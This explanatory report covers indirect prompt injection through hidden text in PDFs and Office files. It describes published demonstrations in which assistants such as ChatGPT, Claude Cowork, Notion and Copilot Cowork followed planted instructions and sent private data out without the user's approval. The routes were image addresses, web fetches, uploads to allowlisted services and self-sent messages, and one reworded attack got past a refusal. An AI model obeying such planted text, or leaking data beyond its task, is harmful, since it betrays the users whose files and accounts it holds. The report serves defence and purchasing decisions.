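# Hidden instructions in uploaded documents, and what it costs to cut an AI assistant's outside connections

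## What a hidden instruction is and when it can leak data

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, including ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants. The attacker places instructions in something the assistant will read, such as a PDF, an email or a web page, to change what the assistant does for somebody else. The attacker often hides the instructions, so the person who uploads the file sees an ordinary document. An assistant that follows the instructions may give a wrong answer. If it also has access to private data and a connection to the outside world, it may send that data to the attacker.

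In November 2026, James Howard ran a harmless version of this, reported in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026). Howard gave an Algebra II quiz to two assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The quiz had five printed questions and an optional challenge. It came in two versions that looked the same, but one also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Each assistant received each file in a fresh session, with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet and no warning that anything was odd. Both assistants solved the visible problems in the plain version, and when given the altered version, they also solved the hidden sixth problem correctly.

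A PDF can contain hidden instructions because its machine-readable text may not match its appearance. Rendering draws the page as a person would see it, while text extraction pulls out the characters regardless of how the page looks. Many assistants read documents by text extraction. Hidden text is text that software can read in a file but that a person looking at the page does not see. The simplest kind is white letters on a white page.

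Howard's hidden text also contained requests for the solver to identify its maker and version and to do something involving a cryptographic signature, along with a line from *The Shining*. The assistants handled these better, and neither visibly went along with any of them. Codex wrote in its answer sheet that the sixth problem was missing from the visible quiz and that it treated embedded notes addressed to AI as document content, but it solved the problem anyway.

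Howard argues that the user's request for a complete answer sheet covered the quiz, and did not turn every string that software can extract from the file into a new assignment. A problem found in the quiz file is arguably part of the quiz, but Howard's view seems right for anyone who has to protect an assistant, since the file's author, not the user, had enlarged the job. Howard admits that the evidence is thin. Each assistant was run once on each version, which produced four answer sheets in all, and there was no control over how either product processed the PDF. The test gives no failure rate, but it does suggest that a hidden request gets further when it looks like the work the user asked for.

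### Why the model cannot tell who is speaking

An AI assistant's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the uploaded file into a single long sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model works on. The model then predicts what comes next. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that, as a result, models follow any instructions that reach them, whether these came from the operator or from somewhere else.

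Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the contents of the form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection and may never get one. A model only predicts the next token, without the distinction a database makes between instructions and data.

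Developers label parts of the stream by source, such as the user, a tool or a web page. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal state which source it attributed a piece of text to. The training text was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Yet when text that sounded like a user was labelled as tool output, the probes still mostly classified it as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an assistant that acts through tools) send data out, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probes showed the least to 70%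 where they showed the most.

So the text's label affects how a model responds, but the way the text sounds affects it more, and the attacker controls that. Models now reject most crude attempts. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested sent the file out in at most 2% of attempts; the exception did so in 26%. Those rates are good enough for most purposes but less reassuring for a security boundary, because an attacker who fails with one wording can try another.

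### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user writes the hostile instruction, usually to get around the vendor's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user or operator places instructions in content an AI system reads, to change what the system does. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the victim's assistant, as long as the assistant reads the text.

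Greshake and colleagues tested the idea in early 2023 on mock applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Instructions on a web page could steer Bing Chat even when the user could not see them. Some hostile prompts that made Bing Chat end the session when a user typed them were not blocked when they arrived inside content. Those products are now out of date, but the roles that Greshake and colleagues described still apply to an uploaded file, where the victim is a user who has only asked for a summary.

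People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison, who coined it after SQL injection, meant the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and he calls a user's own attempts to trick a model jailbreaking. He objects to conflating the two because developers who do so tend to ignore both, since they do not see a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor as their problem.

### Three conditions for a leak

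A model that obeys a hidden instruction has not yet leaked anything. Exfiltration means moving private data to someone who should not have it, and for that, Willison argues, an assistant must combine three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send data out.

A way out is any function of an assistant that can carry data outside the organisation. Examples include sending an email and opening a web address, since the request for the address can contain data. Loading an image from an outside server can send data out in the same way, as can a link that the user clicks.

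A buyer at a company might ask its assistant to summarise a supplier's PDF in which somebody has put a hidden instruction. The assistant can open web pages, and it can search the company's contracts through a connector, a link to another service such as email or a document store (OpenAI calls these apps). To write the summary, the assistant extracts the PDF's text, including the hidden instruction. If the model follows the instruction, it looks up the contracts, which it is allowed to do because the buyer is. It then requests a web address that the attacker controls, with details from the contracts in the request. Finally, it writes a good summary, which is all the buyer sees. This assistant legitimately looks up contracts and opens web pages every day.

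If there is no connector and nothing else confidential in the conversation, the model can still follow the hidden instruction and open the attacker's address, but it can send only the supplier's own PDF. The buyer can easily misjudge whether private data is present, because it includes anything they have typed and anything the assistant remembers from earlier chats. Willison counts such memories as private data in the ordinary Claude chat.

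If the company removes the untrusted content instead, the instruction never reaches the assistant. An assistant that reads only what the company's own staff have written would be safe from this supplier, but it couldn't summarise the supplier's PDF, which was the task it was given. David C recommends a milder rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while a model processes material from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The assistant could still read the supplier's file, but while working on it would lose access to private data such as the company's contracts, which the supplier has no right to read.

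The remaining option is to remove the assistant's means of sending data out. The model may still follow the hidden instruction, find the contracts and even copy them into the summary, but only the buyer, who was entitled to read them anyway, will see them. Willison considers this by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful, though that won't hold for every job. A buyer who only wants the PDF summarised loses very little, but the assistant can no longer check the PDF's prices against the supplier's current website.

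Each condition is necessary almost by definition. It is hard to establish whether a condition is really absent in a given product, since an assistant may have ways to send data out that its administrator has never thought of. Even when all three conditions are present, a leak is not certain, because the model must also follow the hidden instruction, and whether it does varies with the model, the wording, and even from one run to the next.

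A deterministic control is a limit enforced by ordinary software rather than by a model's judgement, so it can stop data from leaving whichever instructions the model obeys. David C wants designers to put more effort into such controls than into keeping hostile text away from the model. A control can block all outside connections, permit only those to destinations on an approved list (an allowlist), or confine the assistant's code to a closed computing environment (a sandbox). A lockdown setting is any setting that removes or limits an assistant's outside connections. OpenAI introduced one for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode, in February 2026.

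### A wrong answer needs no way out

The hidden text in the supplier's PDF could instead have been written to make the offer look better than it is. The assistant would then write a slanted summary, and the buyer would act on it. This attack needs no private data or outside connection, only a model that lets the text affect its answer. Greshake and colleagues classed it separately from data theft, as manipulated content, with wrong summaries and suppressed sources among their examples. A lockdown setting does not prevent it. According to *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI's help page for the setting, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still "cause an incorrect answer".

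Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured how much a hidden instruction can change a model's review of a paper. They had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to two large AI conferences, then review them again with one hidden instruction at the start of each paper and everything else unchanged. In a substantial fraction of cases, papers that had scored below 8 out of 10 rose to 8 or more, which the study treats as acceptance level. The effect differed sharply between model families, so a result for one assistant is weak evidence about another.

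People also try this outside laboratories. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a litigant in Connecticut who put tiny white text into a court filing, telling any AI that read it to side with the filer. The text had no effect on the case because the court does not use AI on documents. Someone working for the court noticed that the pages had too much white space. The litigant called the text an "audit" of the court's systems, but the judge still issued a sanction decision.

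The best figures on how common the practice is come from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those injections contained no explicit instruction, only hidden data, such as lists of skills, placed where screening software would pick it up. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, while a narrower definition that requires an instruction would class it as hidden text. Either way, it misleads an employer who relies on the resulting ranking. A check that looks only for commands addressed to an AI would miss most of those CVs, and it might well have missed Howard's sixth problem, which looked like another algebra problem.

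## What an assistant reads in a file that a person does not see

The buyer who opens the supplier's PDF and the assistant that summarises it use different software, and the PDF format does not ensure that they read the same text. The crudest way to exploit this is to put white text on a white page, but some other methods leave every word on the page visible.

### Why a PDF has two readings

A PDF stores each page as a list of drawing commands. A typical command draws a numbered shape from a font at a particular spot. A viewer can render the page by following these commands, without identifying which letter each shape represents.

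Software that extracts text has to work out which character each number stands for, using information elsewhere in the file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the PDF standard gives software an order of places to look. The software first uses a table that matches each number to a character, if the file has one. Without a table, it uses the names that the font gives its shapes, and as a last resort it treats the number itself as a character code. The table is independent of the shapes, so a file can draw one letter and list another. The fallbacks involve guesswork that varies between programs.

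Extraction software may also ignore the properties that determine whether text is visible, such as colour, size, position and layer, because a program that only collects characters doesn't need them. It may therefore return text that is transparent, lies beyond the edge of the page or belongs to a layer the author switched off.

PDF keeps the two readings separate for good reasons. Some fonts number their shapes in unusual ways, and the table lets people search such a document or copy a sentence out of it. Authors can also attach replacement text to part of a page for accessibility software. Liu and Ming blame the systems that feed PDFs to models, not PDF itself, which is older than language models. Those systems treat the extracted text as equivalent to what the user saw, without checking. If Liu and Ming are right, fixing one extraction program will not solve the problem, because another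 program that follows the same standard can bring the mismatch back.

### Four families of mismatch

Liu and Ming call a PDF with two conflicting readings a "split-view" PDF. They identified 25 kinds of mismatch, which fall into four families:

- hidden text, which extraction returns although rendering leaves nothing for a person to see (11 kinds);
- replaced text, where the file declares different characters from the ones it draws (3 kinds);
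- changed reading order, where extraction returns the visible words in a different sequence (3 kinds);
- font decoding, where information about the font is missing or misleading and the software recovers the wrong characters (8 kinds).

Only the first family needs hidden text. In the other three, a person who reads every word on the page and a filter that searches for invisible text may both find nothing wrong. For instance, if the supplier's PDF has a price table, software that reads down the columns when a person would read across them may attach a price to the wrong product.

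In the tests, 13 of the 25 kinds, all hidden or replaced text, could carry a whole passage, which makes them more useful to someone who wants to give an assistant orders. The other 12 were better suited to corrupting a short answer, such as a reference code. A buyer worried about data theft should therefore care most about hidden and replaced text, while one worried about wrong figures has to consider all four families.

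### Hidden text in Word files

Microsoft Word has a formatting option that hides text. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, by Park for the security company Trend Micro, reported that ChatGPT could extract text hidden this way and act on it. The finding dates from the time of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and Park gives no success rate.

A newer test suggests that ChatGPT has changed. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested Word, Excel and PowerPoint files on products as they stood in October 2026. One file was a compliance report with hidden false claims, including that the company held a security certification. When asked for a summary, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot adopted the false content in all ten trials, while ChatGPT did so in none.

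That zero could mean that ChatGPT's software now discards hidden Word text, or that the model received the claims and ignored them. Another of Li's tests makes the first explanation more likely. In that test, a hidden fragment reversed the meaning of a visible word. The altered word would have looked ordinary to the model, yet ChatGPT again gave the correct reading every time. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, failed both tests in all ten trials. Park's finding therefore seems out of date for ChatGPT, but Word's hidden text still reaches other assistants, including Codex.

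Rejecting every file with hidden text would be a clumsy remedy, because most such files are presumably harmless. Li found hidden text in 7% of a sample of 1,000 Word documents from public collections. Of 312 presentations, 71% had speaker notes, which a slide show does not display but many extraction programs read.

Office files can also mislead an assistant without any hidden text. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, because accountants often show figures in thousands. All four chat assistants reported the larger number in every trial. In another file, a pump's maximum safe pressure appeared only in the footer, which some extraction programs skip. Gemini left the limit out of its summary in all ten trials and Claude in six, while ChatGPT and Copilot included it every time. In this case the person can see text that the assistant misses, and the error is harder to notice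 because the summary contains no false statement.

### What got through to seven commercial services

Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and had a language model propose places where two programs might read a file differently. They turned the proposals into 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF programs. The extracted text differed between programs in 72 groups. Liu and Ming then merged groups with the same cause and kept the mismatches that behaved consistently, which left the 25 kinds. They found no direct counterpart for 14 of these in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

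Liu and Ming first tried 25 small files, one of each kind, on 16 PDF processing tools, and every file produced a mismatch in at least one tool. Ten of the tools both render pages and extract text, so Liu and Ming could compare the text each tool extracted with the page it rendered. All ten had a mismatch on at least one file. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, with 9, partly because its text export failed on several files. PDFium, an open-source library, had the most, with 22.

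The main test used seven commercial services, with the models available in March 2026. Liu and Ming sent realistic one-page documents through each vendor's programming interface, which other software uses to reach a model. Some requests asked for a short news summary, and an attack succeeded if the summary reported a claim that was absent from the visible page. Others asked a question with a short answer, and an attack succeeded if the service returned the altered answer instead of the visible one. Liu and Ming checked every document in ten PDF viewers to make sure the attacker's version did not appear. When they removed the mismatches and repeated the requests 1,260 times, they never got the attacker's claim or answer.

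Every service was vulnerable, from Gemini 3, with 12 of the 25 kinds, to GPT-5.4, with 21. A kind counted if it worked in even one of ten calls, but of the 169 combinations of service, kind and task that worked at all, 161 worked at least eight times out of ten.

These counts are a poor way to rank the services because they weight every kind equally, and an attacker needs only one to work. Gemini 3 had the lowest total, but 10 of the 11 ways of hiding text worked against it.

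The main limit of the study is that its files contained false claims and altered answers but no commands. It shows what reaches the model and how readily the model repeats it, but not whether the model would follow an instruction that arrived the same way. The rate for commands could be much lower. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested refused a plain fake command almost every time, whereas little marks an ordinary sentence as suspect in a document the model has been asked to summarise. Li's Office files contained no instructions either. Both studies are therefore direct evidence about wrong answers, but for data theft they show only the first step, which is that hidden text can reach the model.

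Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper. Discussions were still going on when they wrote it, and they do not treat any vendor's response as confirmation of the problem.

### Why the route matters more than the model

A language model never opens a PDF. Other software first turns the file into text, pictures or both, and which software does this depends on how the file arrives. Liu and Ming repeated their tests through the vendors' web chat products and, for two models, through a cloud company that hosts the model. For five of the services, the number of kinds that worked, out of 25, was:

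| Model | Vendor's programming interface | Web chat | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | not tested |

The remaining two services, Kimi and Qwen, were both at 17 through their programming interfaces and did slightly better in web chat, although the Qwen comparison involved two different models. No route was safer for every service. Someone who tested Claude through the programming interface but gave staff the web version would have missed at least four kinds of mismatch.

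Changing the model while keeping the route the same made less difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ in capability but were vulnerable to the same 15 kinds of hidden instruction. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were each vulnerable to 21, and GPT-5.5 to 18. The three kinds that no longer worked on GPT-5.5 all hid text through extreme size or position. They also failed against GPT-5.4 on Azure, which suggests that the file handling had changed in both cases.

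Comparisons between vendors cannot separate the model's influence from that of the software around it, because both change together. Li separated them by giving GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 identical text extracted from four doctored Office files. All three models gave the false answer in all ten trials of each test. They were always right when the text came from clean versions of the files. A better model did not help, because nothing in the extracted text revealed the problem.

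Products from the same vendor can therefore differ widely. Across Li's five tests, Claude's chat assistant was wrong in 80% of trials and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in 24%. Gemini was wrong in 100% and Google's coding agent, Antigravity, in 22%. Both coding agents tended to unpack an Office file and examine its parts, while the chat assistants apparently relied on a fixed extraction step.

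The choice of model can still matter if it affects how the file is read. The note-taking app Notion lets users choose among several models, and Li tested four on the same documents. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text and were wrong every time. Grok 4.6, which also had a vision model examine the rendered pages, was never wrong.

Running a model on one's own computers does not avoid the problem. Liu and Ming examined what two popular desktop programs passed to a local model, and found the attacker's content for 16 of the 25 kinds with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio.

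Even a setting that sounds unrelated can change whether an assistant receives images of a file's pages or only their text. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, one of the interfaces for using Claude on Amazon Bedrock supplies only the extracted text of a PDF unless the customer turns on citations, which adds page images. A developer who turned citations off to tidy up the answers would also stop Claude from receiving those images.

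### Reading pages as images

An assistant that works only from pictures of the pages cannot read text that rendering leaves out. It also gets the visible words in their visible positions, which avoids problems with replaced text, reading order and font decoding. Liu and Ming call this the strongest defence against split-view PDFs, provided the product applies it consistently.

None of the 25 kinds of attack worked in Gemini's web chat on a one-page file, while 12 worked through the programming interface. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages in front of the page with the attack. Still none worked at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, and the user had no indication that anything had changed. Liu and Ming could not see inside the product, but its behaviour fits a switch from reading page images to extracting text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages.

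They suspect that assistants extract a file's text instead of rendering it because of cost. Li estimates that text extraction is about a hundred times cheaper than rendering an Office document and having a vision model read it. Anthropic's figures for Bedrock show a smaller gap. A three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens as text and 7,000 as text plus images, a difference that adds up over long documents.

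Other products have length limits too. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude's chat product analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages.

Supplying page images alongside extracted text is a much weaker protection than supplying images alone. For PDFs, OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for developers, describes sending the model both the text and the page images. Anthropic does the same through its own programming interface, and so does Google with Gemini 3. The three companies' interfaces let through 21, 15 and 12 kinds of mismatch, respectively. A model given both versions could in principle detect the conflict, but it often relied on the text. So when a vendor says that its assistant "sees" the page, the buyer still needs to know whether the assistant also receives extracted text.

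Using images alone also has limits. An assistant may still read an instruction printed in plain view, even if the user has not scrolled that far. Park also reports that GPT-4o could pick out text in an image that looked blank to a person. What a machine can make out in an image therefore differs slightly from what a person notices, though by much less than with extracted text.

Assistants receive page images mostly from PDFs. OpenAI's programming interface sends only text from Word and PowerPoint files, Claude's chat product extracts only text from files other than PDFs, and Google warns developers that Gemini treats other file types as plain text. This may explain why Gemini's web chat resisted every one-page PDF in Liu and Ming's study but failed all five of Li's Office tests in every trial. Google may also have changed something in the months between the tests. Either way, a good result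 on PDFs is weak evidence of how an assistant will handle Word files.

### What to ask a vendor about file handling

A buyer needs answers for each file type and each route that the organisation will use, because a general answer about "the model" or "our document security" is of little use. If the vendor cannot give specific answers, the buyer should assume that the model receives all the text that software can find in a file.

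- Does the model receive extracted text, page images or both? The answer may depend on where the user puts the file. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a PDF attached to a prompt gets both treatments, while a PDF stored in a project gets text extraction only. It may also depend on the subscription. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* described every plan other than Enterprise as text-only for documents.

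- At what length or file size does the handling change, and does the user see a notice when it does? The buyer should test above the limit as well as below it, with the suspicious content near the end of the file.

- Which kinds of invisible text does the software remove before the model receives the file? "We filter hidden text" could mean white letters only. For Office files, it is worth asking specifically about comments, speaker notes, hidden rows and hidden sheets.

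- Which visible parts does the software leave out or alter? Footers, footnotes and text boxes are common omissions in Word files, and in spreadsheets the question is whether the model receives the stored number or the displayed one.

- Can a user or administrator inspect the text that the model received? Without this, nobody can compare it with the page when an answer looks odd.

- Do uploaded files go into a collection that the assistant searches for other users? If so, Li points out, a misleading document can affect the answers of people who never opened it.

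- Will the vendor announce changes to file handling? Vendors can alter it without notice, so a test result describes the product on the day of the test.

- Has the vendor tested this exact route? Liu and Ming have published their test files, along with a scanner for suspicious PDFs. A familiar name is no substitute for a test: Adobe's desktop Acrobat and Adobe's online extraction service were vulnerable to different sets of mismatches, and each had some that the other did not.

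## How data has left in published tests

Liu and Ming's study follows hidden text only until it reaches the model. Other researchers put instructions where an assistant would read them, used the assistant as an ordinary person would, and received private data at a server or account they controlled. The data left in the address of an image, in a web address that the assistant opened, as an upload to a permitted service, or in a message sent through a connector.

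The cases below are demonstrations, and most come from security companies with products to sell. PromptArmor, which published most of them, sells a service that monitors the AI products a company uses. A successful demonstration proves that data could leave a particular product by a particular route at the time, but it is weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed.

### An image that loads by itself

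The part of a web address after the site's name specifies what the site's server should send back, and the server usually logs the requests it receives. An address can therefore carry text to whoever runs the server, even if the server returns nothing useful.

Many chat assistants can show pictures in their answers. The model writes the picture's address, and the user's browser requests the picture as soon as the answer appears. If a hidden instruction has led the model to add private data to the address, the request sends that data out too. The user doesn't have to click anything and sees only an answer with a picture in it.

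An early case involved Writer, a writing assistant for businesses. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023), a user uploaded a file of client data and gave the assistant a web page as a source for a report. The web page contained instructions in hidden white text, and the file contained Social Security numbers, salaries and revenue figures that PromptArmor had invented. Writer added an image to its answer, and the browser's request for the image sent the file's contents to PromptArmor's server.

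PromptArmor told Writer about this on 29 November 2023. Writer replied on 5 December that it did not consider the flaw a security issue, because real customer accounts could not reach websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw, and published its report on 15 December. Four days later, Writer no longer displayed such images or clickable links.

By 2025, connectors let assistants fetch private files that the user had never brought into the conversation, which put far more data within an attacker's reach. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test of ChatGPT by Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, whose employer sells security for AI agents. When a user uploaded a document containing invisible text and asked for a summary, ChatGPT instead searched the user's connected Google Drive, found API keys (the passwords that programs use to log in to services) and put them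 in the address of an image, without asking for approval. The keys came from a demonstration account, according to OODA Loop, which carries WIRED's report of the case.

OpenAI had anticipated this route, so ChatGPT checked whether an image's address was safe before displaying it. The check blocked the researchers' first attempt, but they succeeded with an image stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The check accepted Azure addresses, and any Azure customer can store an image there and read a log of the requests for it, including any data in the address. OpenAI has since added protections, according to StreamingMeme's *One poisoned file exposed ChatGPT Connector data from Drive* (2025), but that article only summarizes one from WIRED, so it is weak evidence that the route is closed.

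### A web address the assistant opens

An assistant with web access can request a page on its own, and the page's address can carry data just as an image's can. The request usually comes from the vendor's computers rather than the user's browser, so restrictions on which images the browser may load don't affect it, and it may never pass through the organisation's network filters. The user sees at most a note that the assistant searched the web or opened a page.

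In September 2025, Notion released version 3.0, with agents that could search the web. Within a day or so, Abi Raghuram published a way to abuse them. Willison describes the attack in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*. The attack began with a PDF containing white text on a white background. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, read a list of clients with the revenue from each, then passed the list to its web search tool as part of an address.

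Web search can send data out as well as bring information in, because each request contains text the model wrote. People tend to think only of the incoming information, so an administrator reviewing an assistant's functions might well class search as harmless.

The Decoder (2025) reported that Notion responded by requiring users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opens it. Administrators can also set a central policy for such links or turn off the agents' web access. The approval step depends on the user noticing something wrong with a long address. Turning off web access removes that dependence, but staff then lose web search.

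### An upload to a permitted service

A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, while an upload can move whole files. Any assistant that runs code can attempt an upload, because code can send data over a network. Vendors therefore run the code in a sandbox and often restrict it to an allowlist of destinations.

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works on files on a user's own computer. It ran code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) that could contact very few outside addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own programming interface, which the product needs in order to work but which also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account.

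PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of property documents, then uploaded a Word file found online. The file appeared to be a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for an agent, but it contained hidden text. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Cowork used an account key from the hidden text to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The estimate included financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

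Cowork did not prompt the user for approval. A user could have seen the upload by expanding a step in Cowork's activity display, but only if they understood the command shown there. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route. PromptArmor does not give the number of trials for either test.

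Anthropic had known about the flaw for months. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat product and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, where his attack stole a past conversation. It worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for a long time, until a reworked version succeeded. The attack needed network access, which was on by default in some subscription plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

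Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic's reporting programme closed the report within an hour as out of scope. On 30 October, Anthropic acknowledged that leaks of this kind were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake, but Cowork still had the flaw when it was released in January 2026.

After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork can still contact Anthropic's interface, but software inside the virtual machine now rejects any request that lacks the token issued to that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. InfoQ (2026) reported the change in July.

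### A message sent through a connector

An assistant connected to email or workplace chat can send messages. The most obvious leak is a message addressed to the attacker, which vendors guard against by asking the user before anything is sent. But data can also leave through a message sent within the organisation, because email and chat programs load images too.

In one published test, data left through Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works across a user's email, Teams chats and files with that user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

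In PromptArmor's test, the instruction was in a skill file that the user had found online. It took up five of the file's 81 lines, and those five were about as long as the lines around them. PromptArmor does not describe them as invisible, so the attack apparently relied on nobody reading the file closely. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, the agent collected download links to the user's files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. Anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in. The agent put the links in image addresses in a Teams message to the user, and when the user opened the message, the links were sent to the attacker.

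The user saw a completed task and a new Teams message. Copilot Cowork's activity display showed that the agent had posted a message but did not show the message's contents.

PromptArmor ran the attack five times, and it worked every time. At first, Copilot Cowork chose automatically between two Claude models. PromptArmor then selected the more advanced one, Opus 4.7, and the same text worked again. More files leaked because Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for recent documents as part of the user's task.

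PromptArmor attributed the problem to the product's design rather than a single bug, and it reported no fix. Willison (2026) drew attention to the report on 26 May in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. On 19 August, Microsoft repaired another flaw in the same product that had let code in the sandbox reach outside servers, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. An administrator could easily mistake that repair for a fix to the message route.

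Administrators can protect files by blocking downloads from chosen SharePoint sites. Staff can then view those files only in a browser, and cannot print them, sync them or open them in the Word and Excel apps.

### Permitted destinations that an attacker can also use

In the Claude Cowork case, the allowlist worked as Anthropic had designed it. The upload went to an approved address, and the software had no rule about whose account received it. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives an attacker every function available at that address.

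Other vendors had already made the same mistake. In 2023, Google allowed its Bard assistant to load images only from Google's own addresses, but anyone can run a small program at one of those addresses and use it to collect data, as Willison (2023) explains in *Hacking Google Bard*. The instructions in that case came from a Google Doc that someone had shared with the user. The vendor Writer allowed images from Amazon's CloudFront delivery network, where PromptArmor set up its own collection point. ChatGPT's check similarly accepted Azure addresses.

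In January 2026, the email assistant Superhuman permitted images from the Google domain that hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms. Willison points out that anyone can create a form, and that a form can store data sent in a web address. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Superhuman sent the contents of dozens of messages to an attacker's form after the user asked for a summary of recent mail. The company fixed the flaw quickly.

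The newest example dates from December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, Nexo Causal, 2026) describes three ways to use a hostile email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general assistant for office work. The recipient did not have to open the email, because Copilot could retrieve it while handling an ordinary request. In one version, the data travelled in an image address and reached the attacker's server through Microsoft's own search engine, Bing.

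Data can leave through an allowlisted destination if an outsider can open an account or run something there and then read what arrives. Large cloud services usually allow this because they serve anybody who signs up. An administrator reviewing an allowlist would do better to check for such access than to check whether each destination belongs to a reputable company, a check that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic would have passed.

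Allowlists still stop some attacks. OpenAI's check forced Bargury and Sharbat to find another route, and Cowork's list blocked most of the internet. But the entries need to be narrow. An entry for a company's whole domain is much riskier than one for a single function, and Anthropic's fix was narrower still, restricting the function to the user's own session. Rehberger warned on Embrace The Red that other addresses on Claude's default list might be open to similar abuse, although he had tested only Anthropic's.

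### Approval that comes too late

Asking the user before an assistant contacts an outside site can fail, although it seems safer than relying on a list. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a case from January 2026 in which a recruiter uploaded a candidate's CV, a PDF with hidden text, and asked Notion AI to update the notes in a hiring tracker. The hidden instruction led the assistant to insert an image into the tracker, with the tracker's text in the image's address. That text included salary expectations, comments on candidates and diversity hiring goals.

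Notion saved the edit before showing the recruiter a prompt about whether to trust the outside site. The recruiter's browser requested the image as soon as the edit was saved, so the data had already gone when the prompt appeared, and refusing made no difference.

Notion also uses a language model to scan uploaded documents and warn about malicious ones. PromptArmor wanted to test how data leaves, so it did not focus on getting past this scan. Its report is therefore good evidence about the approval prompt, but it doesn't reliably show how often such a CV would reach that prompt.

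Anthropic found the same fault in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the simplest one, Claude Code read the project's settings file at startup, which could contain a command. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads such material.

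A permission prompt works only if the software does nothing risky until the user answers. Saving a draft or showing a preview is risky if it can load something from outside. A tester can easily check for this by refusing the request and then seeing whether the outside server received anything.

Even a permission prompt that appears in time may not help much. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Someone who approves nearly everything is likely to approve a well-disguised attack too, although the 93% figure doesn't measure how often that would happen, since most of the requests were presumably harmless. Anthropic later added a sandbox to Claude Code that denies network access by default, which cut the number of permission requests by 84%.

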